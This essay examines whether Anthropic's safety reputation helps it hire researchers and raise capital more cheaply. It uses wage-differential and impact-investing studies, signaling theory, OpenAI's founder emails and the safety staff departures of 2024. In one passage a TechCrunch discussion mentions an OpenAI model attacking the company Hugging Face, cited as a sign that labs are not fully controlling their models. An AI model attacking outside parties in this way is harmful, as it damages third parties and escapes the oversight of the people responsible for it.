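# Safety reputation as a source of capital and talent for a frontier AI lab

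## What a frontier AI lab needs and what a safety reputation is

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. The best-known examples are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind. They compete for the same scarce researchers and need very large sums of money. Anthropic has spent most of its five years presenting itself as the most responsible of these companies, and many outsiders came to agree. That reputation may have helped it hire and raise capital.

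### What a lab buys

A frontier AI lab spends the most on compute, which includes the chips, data centres and electricity it uses to train models and run them for customers. It also needs researchers to design the models and the experiments behind them, and data, such as text and code, for the models to learn from.

Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, about 70% of it on compute, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects figures on the AI industry. Compute for developing models took $4.1 billion, compute for serving customers took $2.7 billion, and staff and everything else took the remaining $2.9 billion. Epoch AI based these figures on reports from the news site The Information and calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative. But two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their accounts when they listed on the stock market, and Epoch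 AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* shows that compute was also their largest cost.

Researchers cost a lab less than compute does, but that doesn't make them less important. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, labs use most of their development compute for work other than the final training of the models they release. Much of that work is experimentation, and its value depends on who chooses the experiments.

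A frontier AI lab needs outside capital because it has to pay for staff, compute, experiments and model training before it has anything to sell. For a new company, the wait can last years. Anthropic started in early 2021, finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022, and then held it back for more safety testing.

A lab that financed each model from sales of the last one would soon fall behind, because each generation has cost far more than the one before. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 Time magazine profile, reported an estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. Amodei expected frontier models trained in 2024 to cost around $1 billion, and on that trend the next generation would cost closer to $10 billion. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than twice its revenue of $4.5 billion. In the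 periods their filings cover, MiniMax spent roughly six times its revenue and Z.ai roughly eleven times.

The sums have kept growing. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's comparison of the labs cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's operations had begun to generate cash by then. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026. But the company had also signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of future computing capacity, and it cannot cancel most of them if sales disappoint.

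Perrigo listed the ways Anthropic might raise money on this scale in 2024, each of which had drawbacks. Large technology companies might ask for changes to its corporate structure. Selling Claude more aggressively would expose the lab to the market pressures it was worried about. It could turn to the government, or a larger competitor could try to buy it. Anthropic's executives told Perrigo that they expected to stay independent, citing the company's reputation for safety, its staff and its algorithms among the reasons.

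### Effective altruism and the AI safety community

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and, where possible, numbers to look for the ways of doing the most good. Its members compare causes by asking where an extra donation or career would achieve most. Many of them came to prioritize AI risk this way, because the possible harm was enormous and hardly anyone was working on it. The movement lost standing after the fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who identified with it and had invested in Anthropic. A company spokesperson told Perrigo that neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has ever identified as an effective altruist, but called both "clearly sympathetic" to some of the ideas. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who founded a philanthropy that promoted the movement.

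The AI safety community consists of technical researchers and policy specialists who work on preventing serious harm from AI, some inside the labs and others at universities, charities and government bodies. It overlaps with effective altruism. Members disagree about how large the danger is and whether people who fear it should help build the technology. For a lab like Anthropic, the community has been both an audience and a source of recruits. Most of the company's early employees came from it, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), although some prominent members broke with the company before its stock market listing in November 2026.

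### How Anthropic began

Seven OpenAI employees, led by the Amodei siblings, left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021. Seven more colleagues soon followed. Former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Dario Amodei's public explanations have been milder. Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports that he wanted to build a more trusted model, and he spoke to Perrigo about trust and shared values among the founders.

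There were also quarrels. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of both companies for an account that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. They describe a long fight over whether Brockman could join the language-model project, resentment over who got credit for OpenAI's work, and a meeting at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused the Amodei siblings of plotting against him. When Altman asked Dario Amodei to stay, Amodei demanded to report directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. Nothing in the account shows that the concern about safety was a pretext, and both kinds of motive can be real, but saying that the researchers left over safety alone omits a good deal.

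Hagey and Jin also describe a memo that Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI. In it, he divided AI companies into "market" companies, which do good by selling useful products, and "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers of advanced AI. His ideal was a mix of 75% public good and 25% market. This is an unusually specific record of what a founder intended, though it shouldn't be read as a budget.

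### The structure Anthropic built

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against stockholders' financial interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, states that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Public benefit corporation status gives directors room to put safety ahead of profit but does not make them answerable to the public if they decline to.

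The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to supply some of that accountability. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of the board through a special class of shares. Under the plan described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), they would first elect one of five directors and eventually three. By October 2026 they had four of seven seats, one of them vacant, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). But Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's S-1 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

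Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy links safeguards to the capabilities of its models. Anthropic introduced it in September 2023 as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, and repeated that description in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). A rewrite in February 2026 loosened the promise. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

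### What counts as a safety reputation

A lab's safety reputation is outsiders' belief that it gives more weight to preventing harm from AI than its rivals do.

A safety reputation is a belief held by outsiders, so it can be false, and it can differ from one group to another. An investor, a corporate customer and a researcher with a job offer may think quite different things about the same lab. A researcher who accepts the offer can then compare the belief with what goes on inside. A decision to join a lab is therefore better evidence about its reputation than a decision to stay, which can also reflect what the researcher has seen there.

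The belief is also comparative, so it depends on how careful other labs seem. Anthropic says it wants a "race to the top", in which its example pushes other labs to become more careful. After it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies. If rivals caught up completely and outsiders noticed, Anthropic would lose its safety reputation even though it had achieved its aim and was no less careful than before.

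Finally, the belief is about a lab's priorities, not whether the lab is safe. Some critics told Perrigo that Anthropic did important safety research but that its frontier models still added to dangerous competition. Someone who agrees with them could still consistently rank Anthropic as the most careful lab.

A safety reputation is easy to confuse with three related things. The first is safety conduct, which is what the lab does: how it tests models, what it spends on security, when it delays a release. Conduct can produce a reputation. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, and some three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a rush of investment. The delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and many people in the AI safety community took it as a sign that the company meant what it said. But outsiders see only part of a lab's conduct, and often see it late. Anthropic had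 listed its shares eleven days before Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The announcement may affect the company's reputation, but it cannot explain why anyone bought shares at the listing.

Safety marketing is what a lab says about how careful it is. Hagey and Jin report that people inside Anthropic describe its brand strategy as casting the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. The strategy produced a Super Bowl campaign that attacked OpenAI, without naming it, for putting advertisements in its chatbot. The campaign criticized a business model and had little to do with catastrophic harm, but a viewer could easily come away with a general impression that Anthropic is the responsible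 lab. Not everything a lab says about danger is marketing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the part of its S-1 where companies are supposed to list what could go wrong. Mowshowitz thought the same filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

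The Responsible Scaling Policy falls on both sides of this line. Publishing a promise is speech, and keeping it at some cost is conduct.

The last thing to distinguish from a safety reputation is a reputation for reliable products. A bank that buys access to Claude wants correct answers, secure data and a service that stays up. It may have no opinion on whether Anthropic worries more than OpenAI does about losing control of an advanced model. Tully reports that 11,900 business customers were each worth more than $100,000 a year to Anthropic, up from 950 in September 2025. This is strong evidence that businesses find Claude useful, but weak evidence that they think Anthropic is unusually careful. Anthropic itself blurs the distinction. The title of its *Making AI systems you can rely on* would suit a safety institute or a software vendor equally well. Jack Clark, a co-founder, also connected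 safety with commercial success when he told Perrigo that Anthropic's essential bet was to show "that a safer technology makes more money". If he is right, some customers come because of safety work without thinking of it as safety, and their business should not be attributed to the company's safety reputation.

Suppose a lab tests its models with great care but nobody has heard of it. It has good safety conduct but no safety reputation, so its care cannot yet attract applicants or investors. Anthropic was near this position with the general public in 2022, when it had about 50 employees and no product. But it was well known in the small AI safety community, which included many of the people it wanted to hire, so a lab's reputation can be useful even if the lab is not famous.

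By this definition, a careless lab with excellent publicity has a safety reputation for as long as outsiders believe the publicity, and it can get whatever benefits come with one. The definition should not require that the reputation be deserved, because whether a lab is actually careful has to be established with evidence. If investors put money into a lab because they think it is careful, their investment shows only that they think so.

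Customers may trust a lab that safety researchers do not. Whether that lab has a safety reputation depends on what the customers trust it to do. If they only expect its product to work, it has no safety reputation with either group. If they believe it takes more care than its rivals to prevent harm, it has a safety reputation among customers but not among researchers. A single score for trust would hide this difference, which matters because customers bring revenue and researchers bring skills that revenue cannot always buy.

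The first question is whether a safety reputation brings a lab people and money that it would not otherwise have had. The second is whether the lab then uses them for safety work or for more compute and more capable models. Safety work here means research, testing and security intended to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Anthropic's account of itself makes the second question harder to answer, because the company holds that good safety research depends on building frontier models and that commercial success helps to pay for them. On that view, spending on a larger model is partly spending on safety. A sceptic can accept that safety researchers need advanced models to study and still ask how much of that spending the research required.

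## Why a reputation for caution can lower the cost of staff and capital

A safety reputation saves a lab money if researchers will accept less pay to work there or investors will accept a lower return to own part of it. Economists have found both kinds of trade in studies of biologists, online freelancers and venture capital funds, but those studies can't show how much a frontier AI lab gains from such trades.

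### Why researchers might accept lower pay

Economists call the pay gap between a pleasant job and a less pleasant one that needs the same skills a compensating wage differential. Night workers, for example, usually earn extra for the inconvenience. By the same reasoning, an employer that offers something workers value can fill a job at lower pay. At an AI lab, that might be the belief that one's work makes a dangerous technology safer, or at least that one's employer is the least reckless company building it.

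These differentials are hard to measure because able people tend to get better jobs in every respect. A star biologist may have both a higher salary and more freedom to do research than a mediocre one, so a simple comparison would suggest that freedom raises pay. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern held ability constant by studying postdoctoral biologists with several job offers and comparing the offers each person received. He found that the more scientific jobs paid less. The pattern held when he left out universities, but it depended heavily on comparing offers to the same person. Anyone who compares average pay at Anthropic and OpenAI faces the same problem. If Anthropic hired more able people, it could pay more on average and still get a discount on each of them.

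Stern's biologists gave up salary for something they would enjoy themselves, whereas a researcher who joins a lab because of its safety reputation may be giving up salary for a benefit that goes mostly to other people. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modelled such workers, who care whether their employer's mission succeeds.

In one economic model of motivated workers, a project either succeeds or fails, and the worker's effort, *e*, is the probability that it succeeds. Effort costs the worker *e*²/2. The employer cannot observe effort, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus, *b*, for success. A worker who believes in the mission also gets a personal benefit, θ, from success and chooses effort of *b* + θ. The bonus and the worker's belief are therefore perfect substitutes in motivating effort. If success is worth π to the employer and the worker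 has no very good alternative, the employer does best by setting the bonus at (π − θ)/2, or at zero if θ is larger than π.

Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer. A worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.3 and supplies effort of 0.3. A worker with a θ of 0.2 supplies more effort, 0.4, for a smaller bonus, 0.2. The employer's expected gain, before the fixed wage, is 0.09 with the first worker and 0.16 with the second.

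AI researchers have very good alternatives, though, which changes the result. Once a rival's offer is high enough, the lab has to match its value, and the believer's bonus equals an indifferent worker's bonus minus θ. Effort then depends only on the outside offer, so the believer is still cheaper to employ but no longer works harder than an indifferent worker. The discount stays the same size as rivals raise their offers, so it shrinks as a share of pay.

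Besley and Ghatak also argue that, when workers care about different missions, organizations do best if managers and staff share one. Managers who might later abandon the mission will struggle to recruit people who believe in it. A board of trustees that safeguards the mission can help with this "mission drift". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could therefore help with recruitment even if the trustees never overrule anybody. A shared mission also has a drawback, because committed staff resist change and can become less motivated when funders push the organization in a new direction.

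*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two field experiments. In the first, Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. She told some workers, but not a control group, about the company's charitable giving, then asked everyone for the lowest payment they would accept, up to 30 cents, for a one-minute task. She drew the actual payment at random and gave the task only to workers who had said they would accept that amount, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

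Among the 434 workers in the final sample, those who saw the charity message asked for 14.0 cents on average, roughly 12% less than the control group's 15.8 cents, though the difference was only marginally significant. The message had a much larger effect on the best workers. Those with perfect ratings normally asked for about 7 cents more than others, and the message reduced that premium by about 6 cents. In the second experiment, a real start-up hired freelancers on Elance, where jobs were typically worth hundreds of dollars. Applicants who learned about the company's social responsibility bid 44% less for the same work.

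These percentages come from a short online job and should not be applied to careers in AI research. Burbano's finding about top performers is more interesting for a lab, because it suggests that responsible employers can attract stronger workers despite lower pay. Workers' survey answers also suggest that they took the charity message as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly. If AI researchers reason the same way, a safety reputation could attract even people who give little thought to AI risk.

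Lower pay can also help screen applicants. *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, an evidence review from IZA World of Labor, reports that firms with a reputation for social responsibility pay less than others, which puts off people who care only about their own earnings. This screening works only while the pay gap is noticeable, so a lab that matches every rival offer loses both the screening and the savings on pay.

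### What the discount on pay is worth

If 200 researchers each accepted $300,000 a year less than they could earn elsewhere, the lab would save $60 million a year. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to nearly $10 billion between July and September 2026, so a year's saving would have covered about thirteen hours of that spending.

The larger gain is in the quality of the people who join. If those 200 people chose experiments well enough to get the same results with 1.5% less development compute, they would save about another $60 million a year, based on the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on it in 2025. A few of them might have ideas worth far more than that.

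Some candidates may also refuse to work for a lab they consider careless, whatever it offers. For them there is no pay discount to measure, because the lab could not hire them without a reputation for caution. A model cannot show how many real researchers think this way.

### Why investors might accept lower returns

An investor in a young company pays now for a share of its uncertain future value. The investor's required return is the annual growth that makes the wait and the risk worthwhile. The lower the required return, the more the investor will pay for the same stake.

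An investor who requires a return of 20% a year will pay about $162 million ($1 billion divided by 1.2 to the tenth power) for a stake that investors expect to be worth $1 billion in ten years. One who requires 17% will pay about $208 million. At the lower rate, the lab can raise 29% more money for the same stake, or raise the original $162 million by selling a stake 22% smaller.

Three points is a realistic figure for investors who care about more than money. *Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) covers about 24,000 investments by some 3,500 investors in venture capital and growth funds between 1995 and 2014. It classes 159 of the 4,659 funds as impact funds because they had an explicit social or environmental aim alongside the financial one. These earned 4.7 percentage points a year less than comparable traditional funds.

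That gap doesn't prove that investors meant to give up money, because they may have hoped for normal returns and been disappointed. So Barber and colleagues estimated each fund's expected return from the information investors had when it was raising money, then looked at which funds they chose. Investors favoured funds with higher expected returns and also impact funds. The relative strength of these two preferences suggests that investors behaved as if impact was worth 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points of annual return. At those two values, the $1 billion stake would fetch $199 million and $221 million respectively.

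The amount given up varied widely among investors. Development organizations and foundations gave up 3.4 to 6.2 points, while investors legally required to put returns first gave up less. Banks and insurers also accepted lower returns, probably because local investments helped them satisfy regulators or win goodwill. Klement, in *The most important paper to understand ESG investing*, interprets the same results to mean that North American investors gave up only about 1.3 points. At that discount the stake is worth $180 million, so a lab that raised money mainly from typical American investors would get less than half the gain in the first calculation.

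It is also unclear whether these investors would consider a frontier AI lab an impact investment. They paid most for funds that dealt with the environment, poverty, or women and minorities, and showed no reliable preference for funds that invested in small businesses or infrastructure. Barber and colleagues tentatively suggest that people pay more for aims they see as public goods than for things that could be profitable anyway. An investor in Anthropic has to fund both catastrophe prevention, which is a public good, and the sale of a coding assistant, which is not.

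Even if some investors will pay extra, the price of a share depends on everyone who might buy it. Barber and colleagues cite work by the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French on markets in which some investors have tastes of this kind. A simple model of such a market has two groups with the same information and the same attitude to risk. Ordinary investors care only about the payoff. Safety-motivated investors, whose stated reasons for investing include reducing the risks of AI, value the stake at an extra amount *g*. Each investor buys more as the price falls further below what the stake is worth to them, and the price settles where the two groups together want exactly what is for sale:

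price = price with ordinary investors only + λ*g*

Here λ is the safety-motivated investors' share of the money in the market. In the example, *g* is about $46 million. If safety-motivated investors are the only buyers, the price rises by the full amount, from $162 million to $208 million. If they have a tenth of the money, it rises to about $166 million, and if they have a thousandth, the rise is negligible.

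A safety reputation should lower the cost of capital most when a lab is small enough for a few sympathetic people to finance it. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first funding round, is a likely example. As the lab grows to need billions of dollars, it has to sell shares to investors who care only about the payoff, and they increasingly set the price. Sympathetic investors might still accept weak voting rights or a trust that controls the board without asking for the lower price that a purely financial investor would want.

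Ordinary investors could also accept a lower return from a careful lab if they expected it to have fewer accidents, lawsuits or fights with regulators. They would be judging risk rather than valuing safety for its own sake, and their judgement might be wrong. Anthropic's reputation for caution, for example, did not protect it from government intervention. The US government restricted the company's Claude Fable 5 model within days of its public release on 9 June 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

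### When outsiders can tell a careful lab from an imitator

If looking careful brings in people and money, a careless lab has a reason to look careful too. The economist Michael Spence analysed this kind of problem in the 1970s, with education as his main example. Employers cannot observe ability directly, but studying is harder for less able people. A degree can reveal ability even if the student learned nothing useful, because only the able find it worth the effort. Economists call an action that works this way a costly signal.

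A costly safety measure shows that a lab is careful only if its net cost is higher for careless labs, and high enough that they won't imitate it. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $500 million to a lab, and delaying a model would cost it $800 million in lost sales. A lab that cares only about profit will not delay. A lab that also values the avoided harm at $400 million will, because its total benefit is $900 million. Anyone who sees the delay can conclude that the lab cares about harm. If the delay costs only $200 million, both labs will delay, and outsiders can't tell which one cares about harm.

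Signals can also become less convincing over time. If the lab starts raising much larger sums and the reputation becomes worth $2 billion, the profit-seeking lab will accept the $800 million delay as well. A gesture that was convincing when Anthropic had 50 employees may be much less so at its present size.

This is hard to reconcile with Jack Clark's bet that safer technology makes more money. To the extent that Clark is right, a lab that cared only about money would do the same safety work, so outsiders can infer little about a lab's motives from it. Savine, in *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, however, quotes Dario Amodei as saying on a podcast in February 2026 that the company's safety work made the commercial pressure on it "even harder". If Amodei is right, the work is better evidence of the company's motives, though he could easily say this even if it were untrue.

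CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes several kinds of costly signals in AI. One is a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon, which penalises a lab only if it breaks its word. A lab can also sink money into something at the start, such as testing facilities, or take on costs that last for years, such as regular outside verification. Other investments, such as research into models whose workings people can understand, may later be recovered.

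Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, is more sceptical of signals that consist only of words. Rosenstock asks how easily a developer could send a signal without doing what it stands for, and argues that a statement of ethical commitment works only if it reliably accompanies ethical behaviour. But a signal that requires enough sacrifice to be convincing may leave a company unable to compete, and the most persuasive signal a frontier lab could send is to give up frontier development.

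### What safety signals cost a lab that does not mean them

A delayed release is the most convincing of the usual signals of caution because the lab loses sales and perhaps its lead. The strength of the signal depends on how much the lab expected to lose when it decided to wait. When Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, nobody knew how large the market for chatbots would be. The decision is still evidence of caution, but weaker evidence than what the lab eventually lost would suggest.

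Anthropic withheld another model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company published a 244-page report on the model but gave access only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences against its hacking abilities before others had similar tools. In June, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. An insincere lab that copied this would lose about two months of public sales, minus whatever the partners paid, but would get a great deal of attention for having a model too powerful to release. If it was short of computing capacity, it might have had to limit access anyway.

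Outsiders often cannot tell why a lab is holding a model back. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased model, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), listed several possible good reasons for not releasing it. The model might be too specialized to sell or too dangerous to release, or Anthropic might worry that releasing it would speed up its rivals.

Published safety policies are easier to imitate. Almost any company can write one, but following it is harder when it requires something inconvenient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published frameworks and found that the leading developers did not consistently do better on governance than companies with less advanced models. Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%, ahead of Microsoft and Amazon, but some smaller developers also had strong documents. This may be because those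 smaller developers face less pressure to carry out what they have written, so they can make ambitious promises more easily.

A company can also change its own policy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that labs revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally, that no institution can make them delay or withdraw a model, and that competition pushes them to weaken their standards when a rival does. Anthropic, for example, loosened a self-imposed commitment when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The only penalty is damage to the lab's reputation, which depends on people noticing and caring.

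Checking whether a lab has kept its safety promises takes work. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) had to turn broad promises into specific criteria before anyone could check them. For example, general cybersecurity did not count towards a promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information do this checking. An audit comes closer to meeting Spence's condition than a policy document does, because a careful lab pays mainly the auditor's fee, while a careless one must either fix its problems or let the auditor report them.

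Informal assurances are weaker still. A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that the company later released models it described as frontier models. If that is accurate, the assurance helped attract investors and staff who relied on it but had no contract to enforce.

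Governance terms could require an insincere founder to give up a great deal. Trustees who can choose most of the board can, in principle, remove the chief executive, and few people who care only about profit or control would hand over that power. How strongly such terms signal sincerity depends on how likely the trustees are to use their power and whether anyone can stop them. Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so the founders have given up less than it first appears. Public benefit corporation status is an even weaker signal, because an insincere company could adopt it and keep choosing profit.

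Public warnings cost almost nothing to make, so they are a costly signal only if they drive away customers and investors. Anthropic does not behave as though it expects that. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, describes a commercial in which the company presented itself as asking the hard questions about AI. Companies don't usually pay to broadcast a message that they think will hurt sales. Anthropic also risked little when it called in June 2026 for an option to slow or pause frontier development, because a pause that applied to everyone would not put it behind its rivals.

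### Warnings as advertising

Many critics go further and argue that the warnings themselves bring in money, because a machine that could destroy humanity must be extraordinarily powerful and so worth an enormous investment. *AI might “kill us all.” That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes this case, and Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) makes it more sharply. An academic at Trinity College Dublin called one of Anthropic's warnings a "clever marketing trick" (Brennan, 2026, *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as ‘clever marketing trick’*). A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai sees a broader strategy, in which Anthropic's warnings about cyberattacks, its limits on military use and its lobbying together strengthen its market position.

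A serious problem for the idea that a safety reputation attracts capital is that outside observers can't tell why an investor invested. The investor might take a warning as a sign that Anthropic is careful or that it has the best model, and Anthropic gets the investment either way.

The usual reply is that the people giving the warnings believe them. *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, summarized a discussion among TechCrunch editors after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. Anthony Ha thought the researcher differed from executives who talk about risk, because resigning required a sacrifice. Sean O'Kane added that recent incidents, including one in which an OpenAI model attacked the AI company Hugging Face, looked more like companies failing to fully control their models than like publicity stunts.

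The resignation is good evidence that at least one person at Anthropic was sincerely afraid, but poor evidence that Anthropic is careful, since the researcher left because he thought it wasn't. Sincerity also doesn't really answer the critics. Kirsten Korosec, another of the editors, accepted that many researchers and executives are worried, but argued that their warnings can show off a company's abilities whether or not anyone intends it. She suspected that such warnings might raise a company's value in this market, even though they might lower it in a normal one.

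Rosenstock's framework allows the same signal to mean different things to different audiences, including things the sender did not intend. A researcher who worries about AI may hear a warning and conclude that Anthropic takes the danger seriously, while a fund manager may conclude from the same warning that Claude is ahead of its competitors.

The critics have mostly made claims about how investors think, with little evidence of what investors did. Jacobin notes that talk of extinction has not hurt business, which shows that the warnings cost labs little, but not that they help. Investors can look at a lab's revenue, its customers and its models' test results, so they may learn little more from a warning about how powerful the technology is. Warnings probably had more influence when Anthropic had no product to examine.

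The distinction also affects how much credit a safety reputation deserves. An investor who buys shares because a warning made Claude sound powerful has not accepted a lower return for the sake of safety. A rival with an equally powerful model could have attracted the same money without seeming careful.

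## Whether researchers join and stay because of safety

The claim that a safety reputation brings a lab talented researchers has three premises:

- Many of the best AI researchers care about the risk of serious harm from AI.
- They believe that one lab is more careful than its rivals.
- That belief changes where they work.

It is fairly easy to show that researchers worry about AI, but much harder to show that this worry decides which job they take. The evidence that it does is better for the few dozen people who join a lab at the start than for the thousands who join later.

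### What researchers think of AI risk and of the labs

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A lab that appealed only to these researchers would still have plenty of candidates. But their answers about extinction don't show which lab they trust, or whether they would turn down a better offer to work there.

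There is less evidence about how researchers compare the labs. In *The Cult of Anthropic*, Palazzolo describes Anthropic's staff as perhaps the most ideologically devoted of any model developer's, and reports that some researchers call them "cultish". However, some of the staff may have become devoted after Anthropic hired them.

Some outsiders view Anthropic much less favorably. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They might still rank it as the most careful lab, but they don't sound eager to work there. Neither Palazzolo nor Adler gives a count, so it is unclear which view is more common.

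### OpenAI's mission as a recruiting tool

The best record of founders using a mission to recruit is the emails of OpenAI's founders, many of which became public when Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. A jury sided with OpenAI in 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

Three days before OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015, Musk told Sam Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". In his draft, Musk admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, but hoped that the goal and the structure were "what matters most to the best in the field".

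On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a large counteroffer. He thought the recruits were all motivated by the mission but proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. An hour later, he reported that the team felt great and was inviting DeepMind's offers, since DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

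In February 2016 Greg Brockman sent Musk a list of what rivals were paying. Facebook's AI lab had offered Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, about $1.25 million a year. That was nearly $1 million more than an OpenAI salary, though OpenAI also gave its founding team some start-up shares. Like Stern's work on biologists, this compares two offers to the same person, and it suggests a very large pay discount. But it is only one case, Facebook never put the offer in writing, and Zaremba may have wanted to help found a lab whatever its mission.

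Other candidates were less willing to accept lower pay. Andrew Tulloch, who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, was close to joining but worried about the pay cut. Brockman asked whether to hold firm on offers like this one, and Musk replied, "Let's go higher." By January 2018 Brockman was calling the "moral high ground" OpenAI's "biggest tool". He wrote that, to keep it, OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety. In the same email he admitted that OpenAI was losing people, but "pretty much only" over pay. The mission seems to have persuaded researchers to consider an employer with much less money, but OpenAI still had to raise its offers to get some of them.

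Besides safety, the founders promised open research, independence from any one company, and benefits for everybody. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, "for recruitment purposes". So some researchers may have joined for the openness that at least one founder already expected to scale back. Musk also paid attention to appearances. In 2017 call notes that OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he said it was "absolutely vital" not to lose the moral high ground as they moved away from a pure nonprofit.

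### Anthropic's first staff and the departures of 2024

Anthropic's early staff are the strongest evidence that safety can determine where researchers work. According to Nolan, most came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. People who had already built careers around AI risk chose a company that had no product but promised to take the risk seriously, and that promise probably influenced their choice.

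But the founding staff were also following each other. A group that leaves a company together, as the founders left OpenAI, will usually attract some friends whatever it plans to do next. Anthropic has also grown from about 50 employees in 2022 to more than 5,000 today, so the early staff would make up about 1% of the workforce even if all of them had stayed.

More safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024. In May the company disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, announced on 28 May that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the Superalignment mission", in a post that the *‘Anthropic’ directory* on Gwern Branwen's website reproduces. The post is good evidence that Leike expected Anthropic to support the work. But few other employers could offer advanced models to study, so he could have chosen Anthropic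 without thinking it especially virtuous.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, followed in August. He left Anthropic after about six months for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, who led safety at OpenAI, left in November and also went to Thinking Machines, without working at Anthropic. Anthropic therefore attracted senior safety people, but it wasn't their only destination and it didn't always keep them.

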